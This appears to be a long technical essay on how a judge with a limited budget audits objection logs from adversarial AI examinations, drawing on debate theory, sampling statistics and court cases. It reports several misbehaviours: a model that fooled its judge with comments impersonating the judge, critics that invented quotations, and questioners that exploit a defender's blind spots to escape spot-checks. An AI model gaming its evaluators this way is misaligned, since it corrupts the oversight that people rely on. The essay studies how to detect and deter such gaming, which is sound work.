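In the running example, the judge can read 200 of 20,000 turns, and the objections are the best available guide to choosing them. About 8 of 200 turns picked at random from the whole record would contain a faulty question, compared with about 120 of 200 picked at random from the flagged turns. The theory of debate helps explain why objections, which point to specific places in the record, are so useful to a judge with little time.

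### Checking one step of a long computation

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the problem and the debate together, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays its best. In their cross-examination, one debater, Alice, writes out the value of every gate in a circuit, and the other, Bob, names one that he says is wrong. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which gives the 23 bits for about a million gates.

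This works because a list that ends in the wrong output must contain at least one bad gate for Bob to point to, and a correct list contains none. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit to what the judge reads, because only the address of the disputed gate gets longer. Alice still has to write out a million values, and Bob has to check them.

The judge can't do much better than this, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the problem, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read, and be wrong up to a third of the time, lowers that minimum by no more than 3 bits. These proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models would need so little reading.

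Identifying one of 20,000 turns takes 15 bits, and an objection supplies them, so the judge doesn't have to search for the disputed turn. In debate theory, one bad gate in a circuit settles the whole debate. But a log with 1,000 objections contains 1,000 separate disputes, and a ruling on one usually leaves the others open. The theory therefore explains why a single objection takes little work to check, but it doesn't help the judge choose which 200 to read.

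### When a step depends on human judgement

Whether a question is fair is often a matter of opinion, so a step in an argument about fairness may have no fixed right answer. The doubly-efficient debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows for this by having one debater, Alice, report only a probability for each step, such as the chance that a human rater would say yes. If the other debater, Bob, stops the debate to dispute a probability, the judge collects many human judgements of that step. Alice loses if her probability is too far from the share of raters who said yes.

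Alice and Bob decide each step's outcome by each supplying a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, so 0.71 and 0.58 give 0.29. If this fraction is no higher than Alice's probability, the step counts as "yes". If Bob never stops the debate, the outcome of the last step stands.

In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and reports a probability of 3/4 that a human would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob stops her there, the raters look only at that study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them see the flaw.

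The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the debate, but the theorem still requires a huge number. That number depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final result is to errors in the individual steps. If every step's probability shifts by at most ε, the final probability shifts by less than Kε. With K equal to 1, Alice's probability has to be right to within 1/600, and the formula requires almost 20 million samples. A cruder test would need fewer, but measuring a probability near one half that precisely would still take hundreds of thousands. Using all 200 readings on one question would only measure its probability to within about 7 percentage points. A small team can copy the procedure of stopping at a disputed step and checking only that step, but without the theorem's guarantee.

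### Faults that nobody can point to

These protocols assume that someone can and will find the faulty step, and that the judge can recognise the fault from that step alone. Unfair questioning can violate the second assumption, because a series of questions can be unfair even when a judge would accept each one on its own. Suppose the questioner calls the missing error "the omission" at turn 6, "the part you left out" at turn 14 and "what you kept back" at turn 22. By turn 30, the examinee describes its own conduct as keeping things back. A judge who read only one of these turns would probably overrule an objection to it.

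Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a whole series of reports together, to deal with small errors that add up. Similarly, the defender could make one objection that lists several turns, but an objection that lists five turns would use five of the judge's 40 total readings.

The first assumption fails when both sides know that an argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a number that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so at least one of her statements is false. To say which one, he would have to find a factor, and no known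 method does that in a reasonable time. An examinee could end up in Bob's position after agreeing to 30 plausible statements that together imply it meant to deceive the user. It may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to name the turn where it went wrong.

In prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part until a human judges the last one. Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. The part Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 and her reward, which is proportional to his error, is small.

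The method rejects some correct arguments. Bob can defeat an argument by doubting many of its parts a little, so Alice needs an argument that small doubts don't overturn. The computation Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each round. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. The 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) replace Bob's probabilities with random checks and obtain a guarantee for every individual question. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have miscounted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted as support. If Bob checks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching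 a false one, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile.

When the parts have parts of their own, the chances multiply. With a 1 in 4 chance at each of three levels, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and 191 runs give a 95% chance. Each run ends with one human judgement, so checking a single claim would use almost the whole budget of 200. Checking every part would take far more, since 99 parts at each of three levels make 970,299. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking for it.

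A team could apply the same reasoning to its own conclusions. Suppose it concludes that the examinee usually reports its errors, and two-thirds of 300 answers support this. The judge can test the conclusion by reading a random sample of the supporting answers. One bad answer wouldn't refute it, but finding that a quarter were bad would, because only about half of the 300 answers would then support it. If the conclusion depends on a single answer, a sample could miss it, so the judge should read that turn.

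### Objections that could change the outcome

An American appeals court won't reverse a judgment over an unnoticed error that made no difference. The judge of an objection log can similarly save time by skipping flagged answers that the team's report doesn't rely on. If the report relies on only 150 of the 1,000 flagged answers, a judge with a budget of 200 readings can rule on all 150 and have 50 readings left.

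How much this saves depends on how many items turn out not to matter. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a system that compares the reasoning of several AI agents and examines only the disagreements critical to the decision. It used 973 tokens per problem, 44.8% fewer than a judge model that read everything. The saving was much smaller in *Who Should Verify?* (2026), where the task was to find a procedure within one percentage point of the best one on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, while looking up as few correct answers as possible. Checking only the questions that could still change the choice saved 16.5 lookups, or 6.9%, compared with a fixed order. Accepting a procedure within five points of the best reduced the lookups further, from about 222 to 174. In a second test, on numerical reports, most questions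 could still have changed the choice, so the method could rule out few in advance.

The rule also requires someone to decide which answers matter, and an answer that nobody cites can still have done damage. In the running example, about 41% of answers come after at least one question with a sound objection. Because the judge sees only the important turns, the team can't learn from the rulings how often its questioner makes mistakes.

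### Random reading and costly grounds

If the judge reads a random 200 of the 1,000 flagged turns, the team can estimate how many of the objections are sound, which would be about 600, give or take 60. But with a random sample, the judge is as likely to read an objection to a clumsy two-part question about file formats as an objection to a question that produced an apparent confession.

The judge can instead give some grounds a higher chance of selection. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, studied a similar choice while estimating how much grant money went to university research, using 121,070 grant descriptions from American tax filings. Four automated readers had labelled every description, and people could check only a few. With 100 checks, choosing descriptions by both grant amount and predicted label error reduced the error in the estimated total by 42% compared with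 choosing by amount alone. The reference for that result was the label three people agreed on after discussion. When the reference was one person's reading or the majority of the three, the reduction was between 9% and 36%. The method did worse than choosing by amount alone when the predictions were poorly calibrated.

One of those descriptions, the single word "Education", appeared on 45,082 records worth $13.9 billion, so mislabelling it would have distorted the total. Automated questioners also repeat questions. If the same loaded question appears in 60 sessions, the judge should read it early, because one ruling may settle most of them. It won't always settle all 60, since the examinee may have admitted hiding the error in some sessions but not others.

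### Correcting for unequal chances

Favouring some turns distorts the totals unless the team corrects for it. Suppose 200 of the flagged turns concern concealment and 800 concern other things, and the judge reads 100 from each group. The judge upholds 80 objections in the first group and 55 in the second. That is 135 out of 200, which seems to imply 675 sound objections among the 1,000. The correct method is to divide each finding by the chance that the judge would read that turn:

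Estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the turns the judge reads

Here πᵢ is the chance that turn i is in the sample, and yᵢ is 1 if the judge upholds the objection and 0 otherwise. Each concealment turn had a 1/2 chance of being sampled, so the 80 findings from those turns count double, which gives 160. Each of the other turns had a 1/8 chance, so their 55 findings count eight times, which gives 440. The total is 600, which is correct.

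Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is unbiased because a turn with a sound objection adds 1/πᵢ to the total with probability πᵢ, so it adds 1 on average. For this to hold, according to *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026), the team must know every turn's chance of selection from the design of the sample, and no chance can be zero. Very small chances also cause trouble, because a turn with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000 turns if it is selected. Koomullil found that without a minimum chance for every item, the method's confidence intervals missed the true total too often.

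*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) shows the method at about the scale of the running example. A language model had assessed 4,879 documents for details such as names and race, before and after redaction, and a person could check about 100 of them. The researchers gave each short document a 3.84% chance of selection and each long one 0.715%, so each short document in the sample represented 26 and each long one 140. They drew each document independently, which let the sample size vary, and ended up with 103. A judge who can read at most 200 turns should instead draw a fixed number from each group.

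### Triage by a cheaper model

A cheap model can read all 20,000 turns and suggest which ones the judge should see. Pinterest does something similar every day to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how an existing model gives each item a risk score. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by the score plus a small constant, which keeps a low score from ruling an item out. The score isn't used to decide whether an item breaks the rules, and the estimate corrects for the unequal chances of selection, so a bad score makes the result less precise without biasing it.

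Other systems use triage as a filter, and nobody reads what is filtered out. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, measured what is lost this way. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 look for harmful actions in recorded runs of AI agents on workplace tasks. In one version, it audited every action. In the other, it audited only the actions selected by a set of simple rules, which a language model had written and refined.

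| | Every action | Only actions the rules select |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |
| Harmful runs detected | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs wrongly flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |

The rules cut the cost by 69% and halved the false alarms, but detected only 59 of the 81 harmful runs, compared with 66 for the full audit. The full audit caught ten runs that the audit using the rules missed. In five, the rules skipped the crucial action, such as a software upgrade that wasn't on the keyword list or a browser click logged only as a number. In the other five, the auditor saw the relevant actions but judged them too mildly.

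Both detection rates are inflated because the provider's safety filter sometimes blocked the auditor from processing a transcript, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Without those refusals, the rates are at least 64.2% for the full audit and 55.6% with the rules. The rules also did much better on the runs used to refine them, detecting 95%. The unrefined rules detected only 37% of harmful runs in the final test, while still sending 6.64 actions per run to the auditor. A team that uses triage should therefore test it on sessions that weren't used to design it.

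### Why the judge must read some unflagged turns

In the running example, 200 of the 19,000 unflagged turns contain a faulty question. If the judge reads only flagged turns, these 200 have no chance of being selected, so no weighting can account for them. The team also couldn't tell a defender that missed 200 faulty questions from one that missed 2,000.

Finding missed faults by random sampling is slow. The chance that n random turns include at least one faulty question is about 1 − (18,800/19,000)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 283 turns, more than the judge's whole budget. The same formula appears to underlie the figures in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checking whether researchers understand the work their AI systems produce. If a quarter of the audits would reveal a failure, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance of finding at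 least one. When failures are rarer, the paper recommends relying on signs of risk.

| Unflagged turns read | Chance of finding a fault if 200 are faulty | Chance if 2,000 are faulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 67% |
| 50 | 41% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 283 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A small random sample of unflagged turns is still worth reading, because it would expose a defender that misses many faulty turns. If the judge reads 50 unflagged turns and finds nothing wrong, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1,100 of the 19,000 are faulty. Reading them means the judge rules on 50 fewer objections, about 30 of which would have been sound.

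Triage can raise the share of faulty turns among those the judge reads, but how much depends on the model. Suppose a cheap model picks out 90% of the faulty unflagged turns and wrongly picks 1% of the sound ones. Its list would contain 180 faulty turns and 188 sound ones. With about half its entries faulty, the list would be an excellent guide to what the judge should read, though a poor count of faulty turns. A weaker model would help much less. At the rates Wagner measured with a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the list would contain 84 faulty turns and 2,632 sound ones, so only 3% of the turns on it would be faulty.

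Even with the good model, some of the 50 readings should go to turns it didn't pick. If the judge reads 40 turns from the list and 10 from the other 18,632, each of those 10 represents about 1,863 turns. There is about a 1% chance that the 10 include a faulty turn, which would add 1,863 to the estimated number of faulty turns, although only 20 are outside the list. It would be more sensible to report the two groups separately and treat any faulty turn found in the second group as a reason to read more.

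### Drawing the sample after the log is closed

The team can announce the chances of selection in advance, but it should choose the turns only after both sides have finished and nobody can add to the log. If a defender learned earlier which 50 unflagged turns the judge would read, it could go back and object to the faulty ones. The judge would then find no faults in the sampled turns that were still unflagged, and the team would wrongly conclude that the defender misses almost nothing. A questioner that knew the list beforehand could take care over those turns only. Closing the log first also ensures that every turn has a chance of selection. If the team restarts 120 sessions after drawing the sample, the restarts could add as many as 2,460 turns that had no chance of being selected.

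Anyone who controls the random numbers can choose which turns the judge reads, and Alice and Bob's method of combining their numbers prevents this too. The questioner's side and the defender's side each submit a number, and the software adds them and uses the fractional part of the sum to make the draw. The result is truly random if either number is, provided neither side sees the other's number before submitting its own. The team should log both numbers so that anyone can repeat the draw and confirm that the team didn't keep drawing until it got a sample it liked.

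On a long project, the judge can start reading before the end. Koomullil's method samples in two waves and uses the labels from the first to set the selection chances for the second. Each wave's chances are fixed before any of its labels are known. A team could close the log on the first 100 sessions and have the judge read 40 turns. Then, when choosing turns from the other 400 sessions, it could give more weight to the grounds that turned out to matter. The judge may also notice something suspicious and want to read the turns around it. This is worthwhile, but the team should leave those turns out of its estimates because their chance of being read is unknown.

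## Rulings by a weak judge and what a late ruling can repair

Sending the right 200 turns to the judge achieves little if the judge rules on them wrongly. Nobody appears to have measured how often people or models rule correctly on objections to questions. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a limited judge reads opposing arguments and decides which side is right.

### How well limited judges decide

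Carro and colleagues asked non-experts recruited online to choose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development. In the debate condition, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which defended one statement each in three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When a single copy argued for one statement with no opponent, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate result comes from only some of the study's 507 human decisions, which were spread over five conditions.

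More confident participants were more often correct. Among all participants who had read a debate, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only about 28% of the judgements were that confident. A team could add a confidence field to the objection log and send low-confidence rulings to someone else.

Debate had mixed effects on models' accuracy. GPT-5.2's rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop wasn't statistically significant, and accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Having three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 vote gave no significant gain, and forcing three copies to agree made the three copies worse. Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58.3% to 64.3%, in panels of seven drawn from different models.

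In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared each judge's performance with and without the critic, across five pairs of models. On a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, the critic improved three of the judges by 7 to 16 points and made no difference to the other two. The three that improved had a critic better than they were at spotting wrong solutions, and they checked what it said. The other two had a critic no better than themselves, and they checked less when there was a critic. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, one of these two, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% without a critic and 16–31% with one.

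In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model for a long time, rewarding it for maths solutions accepted by a weaker judge model that was never updated. The trained model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. Adding a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, kept the judge's accuracy stable for much longer. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the latter two.

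These results conflict less than they seem to, because debate helps when it gives the judge information it lacks and can use. Carro's human judges knew little about the topics, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 already got 85% of the answers right, so debate could correct few errors and risked turning many right answers into wrong ones. In the programming problems, a critic can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through it. Kenton and colleagues instead measured whether a judge keeps working while training pushes a model to exploit it.

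In an objection log, the defender's objection serves as the critique and the questioner's reply as the rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and that rebuttals added nothing. But when Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, a rebuttal helped. Critics facing the weakened judge often bluffed, sometimes by inventing quotations from the solution. Even with the normal judge, critics with no word limit won almost every debate by writing at length. The team should therefore limit the length of objections and replies and have software check every quotation against the transcript.

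### Ruling on an objection is a narrower task

To rule on an objection to "When did you decide to hide the error?", the judge only has to check whether anything earlier in the session established that the examinee hid the error. It doesn't need to know whether the examinee actually did. This is closer to applying a rule than to settling a debate, and models are fairly good at applying legal rules. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranks models on a set of legal reasoning tasks, and in October 2026 the best, Claude Fable 5, scored 88.6%. One LegalBench task is deciding whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, a common ground for objecting at trial. *FramingQA* (2026) uses that task to test whether the wording of a prompt changes the model's answer. This matters because both sides will word their arguments to suit themselves.

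Models may also be less swayed by irrelevant factors. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an experiment by Eric Posner and his collaborators on a war crimes case. Human judges were slightly influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was, but the AI models weren't. Indifference to sympathy would be a weakness in a judge who has to weigh overall fairness, but it suits one who applies a fixed list of grounds.

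Court simulations come closer to the task, but most don't measure performance on it. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) concentrates on the quality of the final judgment. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also examined how a simulated judge ran the trial. Three legal experts compared 20 simulated criminal trials with transcripts of the real ones. They preferred the simulated judge overall in 95% of cases, but on keeping cross-examination lawful they preferred it in only 55%, its lowest score on any aspect. In one case the simulated prosecutor asked leading questions where the real one had asked proper ones. The experts compared whole transcripts, so these figures don't show how often the simulated judge would rule correctly on a particular question.

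A model's rulings can also be consistent without being right. In *TenetBench* (2026), a model judge decided whether answers broke clauses of professional codes of ethics, and quoted the words it relied on. Three more runs on 300 records agreed with one another every time and matched 298 of the original verdicts. But 85 of the 1,343 passages the judge quoted didn't appear in the answer. A team that asks the same model three times and takes a majority vote may therefore get the same mistake each time.

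Letting the judge answer "cannot tell" may not help much either. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that model judges give such verdicts too rarely when the instructions allow them, even after listing evidence on both sides. The team could instead ask for the evidence first and have software mark the ruling as doubtful if the judge lists evidence for both sides.

### Correcting the count for the judge's errors

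Suppose the judge upholds 80% of sound objections and 20% of meritless ones. In the running example, a random sample of 200 from the 1,000 flagged turns would contain about 120 sound objections and 80 meritless ones.

| | Upheld | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound objections | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Meritless objections | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

The judge upholds 112 of the 200, or 56%, although 60% are sound. The team sees only the 56%, but it can work backwards if it knows the judge's error rates. Let p be the true share of sound objections, s the share of sound ones the judge upholds, and f the share of meritless ones it upholds. The share upheld, q, is then

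q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f) = (0.56 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.60

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. With a perfect judge, 200 readings give an estimate of 600 sound objections, plus or minus about 60. With this judge, the margin is about 110. With a judge who upholds 60% of sound objections and 40% of meritless ones, the margin is about 345, which makes the estimate almost useless. If the judge upholds both kinds equally often, s − f is zero and the rulings contain no information about p.

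The team also has to estimate s and f, which it can do by giving the judge test objections whose correct rulings it knows. Errors in these rates cause errors in the estimate of how many objections are sound. If the judge upholds only 70% of sound objections but the team assumes 80%, it will see 50% upheld and estimate that 50% are sound. Testing the judge on 50 sound and 50 meritless objections would still leave each rate uncertain by about 11 percentage points, and would use half of a scarce judge's 200 readings. The extra readings hardly matter if the judge is a cheap model. The test objections should resemble the real ones, since a judge who is good at spotting compound questions may be poor at deciding whether an earlier turn proved a fact.

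The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which rulings were wrong. The judge rejected 88 objections, of which 24 (27%) were sound, and upheld 112, of which 16 (14%) were meritless.

If the team has both a cheap model and a scarce expert, the model could rule on all 1,000 objections and the expert could hear appeals. At the same error rates, the model would reject 440 objections, including 120 sound ones. An expert who reread 200 of the rejections at random would find about 55 of those 120. Rereading 200 of the 560 upheld objections instead would find about 29 meritless ones. The better use of the expert's time depends on whether it is worse to keep an answer to a faulty question or to lose an answer to a fair one.

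### Can a sample decide the entries nobody read?

In *American National Bank and Trust Company of Chicago v. Equitable Life*, Manion (2005) reversed a penalty in which a lower court had applied the result for most of a sample to a whole privilege log. A team with 800 flagged turns still unread may be tempted to do something similar and treat them all the way the judge treated most of the sample.

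Equitable, an insurer, gave more than 20,000 documents to an investment partnership called Emerald and withheld about 750 as privileged. After several revisions, its privilege log still had 432 entries, about half a box of paper. The magistrate judge refused to read them all and instead reviewed two small batches. The first was every fifteenth document, up to a total of ten, and he found six fully privileged, two partly privileged and two not privileged. Emerald chose the 14 documents in the second batch, and he found eight of them fully privileged.

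For his final test, Emerald would pick any 20 of the remaining documents, and if four or more contained unprivileged material, Equitable would have to hand over everything on the log. He found four but at first announced no penalty, because he remembered the limit as "four and no more". Emerald corrected him. After a recess he added a fifth document and ordered Equitable to disclose the whole log, including 33 documents that he had himself found to contain privileged material. He admitted that he had no direct information that Equitable was acting in bad faith, but he inferred bad faith from the failure rate.

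The appeals court reversed him for two reasons. Equitable had lost its privilege because it honestly disagreed with the judge too many times, in an area of law where it is hard to tell what is privileged. The sample was also arbitrary, because Emerald had every reason to pick the weakest entries and needed only four bad ones out of more than 400. Manion wrote that the magistrate judge should have read every document Emerald contested, or had a special master do it, even if that meant reading the whole half box.

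A random sample would have answered the complaint about cherry-picking but wouldn't have justified the penalty. Five failures in a random 20 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Even if the team knew that exactly a quarter of the entries were wrong, the other three-quarters would be right, and the team couldn't tell from the rate which ones those were. A cut-off of four in 20 is also harsh on honest mistakes, because a random 20 from a log that is only 10% wrong will contain four or more bad entries about 13% of the time.

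For an objection log, the team can therefore use a random sample to estimate how many objections are sound or to decide whether to get more readings, but not to rule on the other 800. If it struck all 800 answers because most of the sampled objections were sound, it would lose about 320 answers to fair questions. It would do better to work out its conclusion both with and without the unread flagged answers. The missing rulings matter only if the two conclusions differ.

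A judge can't always read everything, though. In a later case in the Northern District of Illinois, a plaintiff asked the court to find that the defendants had waived privilege for all 20,790 documents on their log, nearly 50 times as many as Equitable's. A cheap model could read a log of that size, but the result would include its errors.

### What each remedy can repair

By the time the appeals court ruled, Emerald had read Equitable's documents, including a company lawyer's assessment of Emerald's claims. The court ordered Emerald to return everything except the five unprivileged documents, but conceded, "We cannot wipe Emerald's collective mind clean." A ruling on an AI examinee's answer has the same limits if it comes after someone has used the answer.

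| Remedy | Before anyone uses the answer | After training on it | After a decision based on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strike the answer | Keeps it out of the evidence | Leaves the trained model unchanged | Leaves the decision standing until someone reconsiders it |
| Ask again from a saved state | Replaces the answer and any later ones it influenced | Supplies better data for a new training run | Supplies evidence for a new decision |
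| Rescore the session | Corrects the score | Shows how wrong the reward was | Shows whether the decision should change |
| Discard the session | Removes the answer and everything after it | Leaves the trained model unchanged | Leaves less evidence for a new decision |
| Penalise a party | Repairs nothing, but may deter | The same | The same |

Telling the scorer to ignore a struck answer it has already read is unreliable. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a study of simulated jurors, found that language models, like human jurors, form early impressions that stick. But the team can start a fresh copy of the scorer that has never seen the answer, which the court couldn't do with Emerald. This is simple if the scorer rates each answer separately. If it gives one score for the whole session, the fresh copy has to read the session with the answer removed, and any later answers that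 refer to that answer will reveal part of it.

Asking again from a saved state repairs more, because it also replaces the answers that came afterwards. The technique is already routine in training. For example, Kenton and colleagues picked a random turn in each debate, kept everything before it fixed and sampled several continuations. The team should still keep the old answer on the record.

Discarding whole sessions is the safest way to remove a bad question's influence, but it loses a lot of data. If the 600 sound objections in the running example fall at random, about 70% of the 500 sessions contain at least one, so the team would discard roughly 350 sessions. This remedy makes the most sense for questions that affected everything after them, such as one that introduced an exhibit with hidden instructions.

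Once a model has trained on a bad answer, the answer's effect is much harder to remove. Each training step changes the model's weights slightly, and deleting the answer from the data afterwards doesn't change them back. The dependable repair is to return to a copy of the model saved before it trained on the answer and train again without it, which may cost far more than the questioning did. The team should log when it uses each answer so that it knows which copy to return to. It can't rely on seeing the model get worse. Kenton and colleagues could watch accuracy fall because maths problems have known answers, but most questions about a model's conduct have no answer key.

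It takes far less work to keep flagged answers out of training until someone has ruled on them, or for good if nobody ever does. Leaving out all 1,000 would remove 5% of the data, including the answers to 600 of the 800 faulty questions, without any rulings. It would also remove 400 answers to fair questions and let a defender keep any answer out of training by objecting to the question. Even so, leaving out a good answer is probably a better mistake than training on a bad one. Elasky and colleagues point out that rewarding a bad answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while failing to reward a good one only withholds a lesson. By the same logic, a judge who rules on training data should uphold doubtful objections.

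A late ruling can repair a decision only if the decision can be reversed. If the team cancelled a model's release because of an apparent confession, and the judge later finds the question unfair, the team can rescore the sessions and reconsider. If it released the model's weights for anyone to download because of a misleadingly reassuring answer, it can't get them back. Before the team does anything irreversible, it should get rulings on the flagged answers that the decision relies on. When it reconsiders a decision, someone who hasn't read the struck answer should make the new one, if the team still has such a person.

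Penalties don't repair the record, and an unreliable judge will often penalise the wrong side. If the team penalised the defender for every rejected objection in the example, 27% of the penalties would be for sound objections. If it penalised the questioner for every upheld objection, 14% would be for fair questions. Penalties can also come too late or without warning, which is why an appeals court reversed the penalty in Security National Bank.

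Judging a party on its corrected total over many rulings is fairer than penalising single rulings, but it can detect only large differences. After 200 rulings from the weak judge, the team would estimate that 40% of the defender's objections were meritless, give or take 11 percentage points. That would distinguish this defender from one with a rate of 10%, but not from one with a rate of 35%.

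## How the spot-check rate changes what each side does

Penalties may discourage people or models from spoiling a record, though they don't repair one that is already spoiled. The size of the penalty needed depends on how often the judge checks.

Suppose the defender in the running example is considering a meritless objection to an awkward question. If nobody catches it, the defender gains V, perhaps because the team gives the answer less weight. If the judge reads the objection and rejects it, the defender gains nothing and loses L, perhaps as points off its score. Let p be the probability that the judge catches it. The objection is then worth (1 − p)V − pL on average, and it doesn't pay when

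p(V + L) ≥ V

A judge who spends all 200 readings on the 1,000 flagged turns has a 20% chance of reading any given one. If the judge rejects 80% of the meritless objections it reads, p is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the penalty L has to be at least 0.84/0.16 = 5.25 times V.

### What honest objectors pay

The same judge also rejects 20% of sound objections. An honest objector therefore has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of receiving the 5.25V penalty, so the expected loss is 0.21V for each sound objection.

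| Flagged turns read | p | Smallest penalty that works | Expected loss per sound objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.25V | 0.05V |
| 500 | 0.40 | 1.5V | 0.15V |
| 200 | 0.16 | 5.25V | 0.21V |
| 100 | 0.08 | 11.5V | 0.23V |
| 50 | 0.04 | 24V | 0.24V |

Below about 200 readings, the last column hardly changes. Rarer checks need a heavier penalty but penalize honest objectors less often, and these two effects nearly cancel. The judge's accuracy matters much more. With 200 readings, the expected loss is 0.04V if the judge is right 95% of the time and 0.59V if the judge is right 60% of the time.

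Whether that loss deters an honest defender depends on what it gains by objecting. A defender that also gains V from a sound objection still comes out 0.75V ahead. But an independent defender with no stake in the answers gains nothing, so it would do best never to object. The team can fix this by giving it a bonus, equal to the penalty, for each objection the judge upholds. A sound objection then has a 16% chance of the bonus and a 4% chance of the penalty, and these chances are reversed for a meritless one, so the defender gains on average by objecting whenever the objection is more likely sound than not.

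Setting the penalty well above the minimum makes a partisan defender more cautious too. At a penalty of 5.25V, a meritless objection only breaks even, so any objection with some chance of being sound is worth making. At 10V, the defender should object only if it is at least 58% sure the objection is sound.

The team can also lower V by using an answer as normal until the judge upholds an objection to it. The objector then gains nothing from a meritless objection that nobody reads, but sound objections that nobody reads don't protect anyone either. Keeping every flagged answer out of training raises V.

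### The questioner's risk

A questioner may ask "When did you decide to hide the error?" because the answer will sound like a confession. Let W be the questioner's gain if the answer stands and M its penalty if the judge rules the question improper. The condition has the same form, but the questioner risks the penalty only if someone objects or the judge samples the turn.

In the example, the objecting side flags 75% of faulty questions. If the judge reads a fifth of the flagged turns and upholds 80% of sound objections, a faulty question has a 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12% chance of being caught, and the penalty M must be at least 7.3W. Moving 50 of the judge's 200 readings from flagged turns to random unflagged ones lowers that chance to about 9% and raises the necessary penalty to about 10W, because unflagged turns are rarely faulty.

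These figures assume that the questioner can't predict which faults the defender will miss. A questioner that has learned the defender's blind spots can ask only improper questions that the defender won't flag. If the judge reads no unflagged turns, the questioner has no risk of being caught. If the judge reads 50 at random, the risk is about 0.2% per question, and the penalty would have to be 474W to deter it. So a random sample of unflagged turns is a weak deterrent. Triage works better. If a cheap model's list of 368 suspect turns includes 90% of the faulty ones, and the judge reads 40 turns from that list, the risk rises to about 8% and the necessary penalty falls to about 12W.

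### When the checker has incentives too

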